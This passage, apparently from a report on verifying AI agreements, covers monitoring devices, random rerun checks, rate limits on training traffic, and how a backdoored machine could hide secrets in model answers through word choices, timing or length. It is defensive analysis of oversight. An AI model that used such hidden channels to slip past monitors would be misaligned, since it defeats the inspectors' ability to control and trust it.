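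The device also has to read the traffic unencrypted. If the large machine encrypted its answers, the device could count the bytes but not check their contents, and stolen data would look just like an encrypted answer. The device could instead encrypt each message itself after checking it, but the inspectors would then have to examine its random-number generator and key storage, which are the hard parts of an open security chip.

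A record of the traffic can help inspectors check what the large machine did. Suppose its owner declares that every answer comes from a certain model. The device stores a fingerprint of each question and answer. Later, the inspectors choose some of the questions at random and have another computer run the declared model on them. If 0.1% of the answers came from something else and the inspectors rerun 5,000 questions, they have a 99.3% chance of finding at least one such answer. The second computer also has to be large, and the inspectors cannot fully inspect it, so it should have different processors that are unlikely to contain the same backdoor.

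### Messages hidden in permitted traffic

The large machine could still send out secrets inside answers that look normal. Language models often have several suitable words to choose from, and a backdoor could use those choices as a code. If each token hides one bit, a 500-token answer hides 500 bits, which is enough for a 256-bit key. A million such answers a day would carry 62.5 megabytes, and at that rate sending a terabyte of model parameters would take about 44 years.

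The inspectors can make this harder by limiting which answers the machine can give. A model normally picks its words partly with random numbers. If the small device supplies and records these numbers, the declared model should give one particular answer to each question, and a rerun would reveal any other answer. In practice, different processors round numbers differently, which occasionally changes a word. If the inspectors have to tolerate a difference in one token in a hundred, and each difference can hide one bit, a full answer can still hide five bits. Sending the terabyte would then take about 4,400 years, but sending the key would take only 52 answers.

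The timing and length of answers can also carry hidden messages. To counter this, the device can pad answers to a standard length and send them at fixed times, but this slows the service and wastes some capacity. An incoming question could also carry a hidden message, such as the trigger for a backdoor, and the device would accept it if it looked ordinary.

In their 2025 proposals for verifying AI agreements, Baker and colleagues consider separate monitoring devices attached to AI chips, as well as security features built into the chips. An agreement might, for example, allow a data centre to run existing models but not to train large new ones. Training normally splits the work among many accelerators, which must repeatedly exchange results. For a model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each, one full exchange is 2 terabytes. If inspected devices limited the links between groups of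 accelerators to 125 megabytes a second, each exchange would take about four and a half hours.

Developers could compress the results or exchange them less often, so inspectors would have to account for these methods when setting the limit. The devices also could not detect training that fits within one group of accelerators and sends nothing out. To rule that out, inspectors would have to keep each group too small for the forbidden work or find a way to examine the activity inside it.
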